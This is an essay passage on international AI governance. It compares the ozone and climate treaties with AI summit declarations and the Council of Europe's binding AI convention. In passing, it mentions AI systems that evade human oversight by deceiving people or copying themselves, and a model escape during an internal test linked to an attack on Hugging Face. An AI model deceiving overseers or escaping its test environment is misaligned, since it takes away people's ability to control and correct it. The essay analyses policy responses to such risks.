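After 1987, governments needed to know how to comply with the ozone treaty as well as how bad the danger was. The treaty's members set up panels, with many engineers from industry, to find out how each use of CFCs could end. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives these panels much of the credit for the rapid tightening of the rules. An AI equivalent might be a tested way to check that a laboratory has kept to a limit without exposing its trade secrets.

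### Climate talks with informed delegates

Climate negotiators have had even more scientific help. Since 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has published regular assessments of the evidence. Governments approve the summaries line by line, so their delegates can hardly claim not to know what the summaries say.

Countries' duties under the climate treaties have nevertheless stayed weak. The 1992 climate convention set no binding limit on any country's emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut theirs by about 5% on average. Before the Kyoto talks finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that limited American emissions but not those of developing countries, or that would seriously harm the US economy. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada later withdrew. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country must submit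 a target but has no legal duty to meet it.

Ignorance may still have played a part, because the people who negotiate a treaty are not the ones who ratify it. Diplomats may have understood the science while many legislators doubted it, which probably made American ratification harder. But the unanimous vote must have included senators who accepted the science, and the resolution's objections were about cost and the lack of limits on competitors such as China.

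The Kyoto estimates also exaggerate the contrast with ozone. The treaty covered only a few years of emissions from some countries, so its benefits were bound to be small, and later estimates of the damage from warming are generally higher. Clean energy has also become much cheaper since 1997, and countries have built a great deal of it, often without a treaty requiring them to. This again suggests that lower costs can lead countries to act where decades of warnings did not.

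### What governments have signed on AI

Governments have produced several texts on AI since 2023, most of them at international summits. These texts show how hard it has been to write one that names a serious danger, creates legal duties and includes the leading AI powers.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. They mentioned cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation and possible loss of control over systems that don't follow human intentions. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from a group that did not include China signed a statement that was more specific about how AI systems might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves.

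The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 called for AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe. Its 61 signatories included China, France, Germany and India, but not the United States or Britain, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China again both signed the same statement, along with more than 80 other governments. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and relied on voluntary projects.

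In February 2026, governments had far more evidence about AI systems that deceive people than they had in November 2023, yet they included less about that danger in the New Delhi declaration than in the Bletchley one. Ignorance does not easily explain this. It was partly due to the hosts' priorities, since France and India wanted their summits to focus on investment and development. But a vague text was also the easiest way to get the United States and China to agree to the same declaration again.

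The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026, returned to specific dangers, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists as cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and to publish the results of model evaluations, except for sensitive details, in a shared public collection. Developers promised to build shutdown mechanisms into their models. Governments said they would clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

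Much of this would have been useful after the attack on Hugging Face. It may also be a response to recent cases. The contacts that led to the Call were already under way at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, a month before the attack was disclosed, so Mythos Preview, which had alarmed finance ministers in April, is the likelier influence.

The Paris Call creates no legal duties. The French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, and that the Call commits developers to accept outside testing only "where appropriate". The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China.

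Leaders or senior ministers from ten governments, including France as host, took part in the meeting in person or by video. At most six governments signed the Call that day, so at least four heard the whole discussion without signing, though they still can. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was present. Few people in any government knew more about the subject, but the United States did not sign. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, now wants to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, a group that includes both the United States and China.

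### The Council of Europe's binding treaty

The only one of these texts that is legally binding is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that it took two years to draft and that the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, took part in the negotiations. China did not take part.

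The convention covers threats to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its parties must protect elections and public debate from harmful uses of AI, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*, which lists the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada among the signatories. The duties apply to a signatory only once it has ratified. The European Parliament approved the EU's accession in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the EU's governments still had to give final approval, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*.

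The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence took two years, while talks on autonomous weapons have taken 13 to reach the drafting stage, because the convention's negotiators left out most of what governments would have fought over. National defence is outside its scope, and states may exempt activities that protect national security. They must apply its rules to public bodies and companies acting for them, but can choose other ways to deal with the rest of the private sector. North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised this kind of flexibility when his country signed, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

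The convention also generally exempts research on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could dispute whether that exception covers the internal test behind the Hugging Face attack, but preventing such escapes was not the treaty's purpose.

| Agreement | Dangers it covers | Binding? | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
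| Bletchley, 2023 | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | No | Neither the US nor China |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Weapons and systems that evade oversight | No | China |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Safety in general terms | No | US, Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Safety in general terms | No | Neither the US nor China |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | No | US, China, Google, Meta |
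| Council of Europe, 2024 | Harm to rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, once ratified | China |

The Bletchley Declaration is the only entry in which the United States and China both endorsed a clear warning about loss of control, and it did not require either country to do anything.

### Inferences from four cases

Delegates had good information about the danger in all four of the earlier negotiations that matter most here. The results varied with how much the leading states would have to give up by accepting limits.

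| Case | Cost to leading states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Low | Binding cuts, then a phase-out |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Binding ban |
| Climate | High | Weak duties, with large emitters outside Kyoto's limits |
| Autonomous weapons | High | No binding rules so far |

Two well-informed negotiations out of four therefore failed to produce strong rules, which is enough to show that knowledge does not guarantee them. It is much weaker evidence that cost decides the matter. If two of four cases succeed and cost has nothing to do with it, the chance that the successes are exactly the two cheap ones is:

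1 / 6 ≈ 17%

Even this overstates the evidence, because these cases are famous and their costs are easier to judge once the result is known. A fair test would need dozens of negotiations and cost estimates made before the talks began.

The cases also cannot show whether governments can agree on binding rules without knowledge of the risk, because all four sets of delegates had some. The ozone talks suggest that governments need at least some. Without Molina and Rowland's work, no government would have had a reason to restrict a useful and apparently harmless chemical, however cheap the alternatives were.

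AI lacks both of the advantages that scholars credit for the Montreal Protocol's success. AI experts agree less closely than the ozone experts Haas studied. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, drew on more than 200 specialists and found that opinions differ on how likely and how severe the main dangers are. The states that lead in AI also expect heavy losses from slowing down. The lack of either advantage might be enough to prevent a treaty, and these cases cannot show which would be more useful to supply first.

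Some AI measures resemble the ozone rules more than the climate ones. Like American cuts in CFCs, a national rule requiring developers to report when a model escapes its test environment would benefit the country that adopted it even if no other country did the same. A cap on how capable new models can be would help only if rivals accepted one too.
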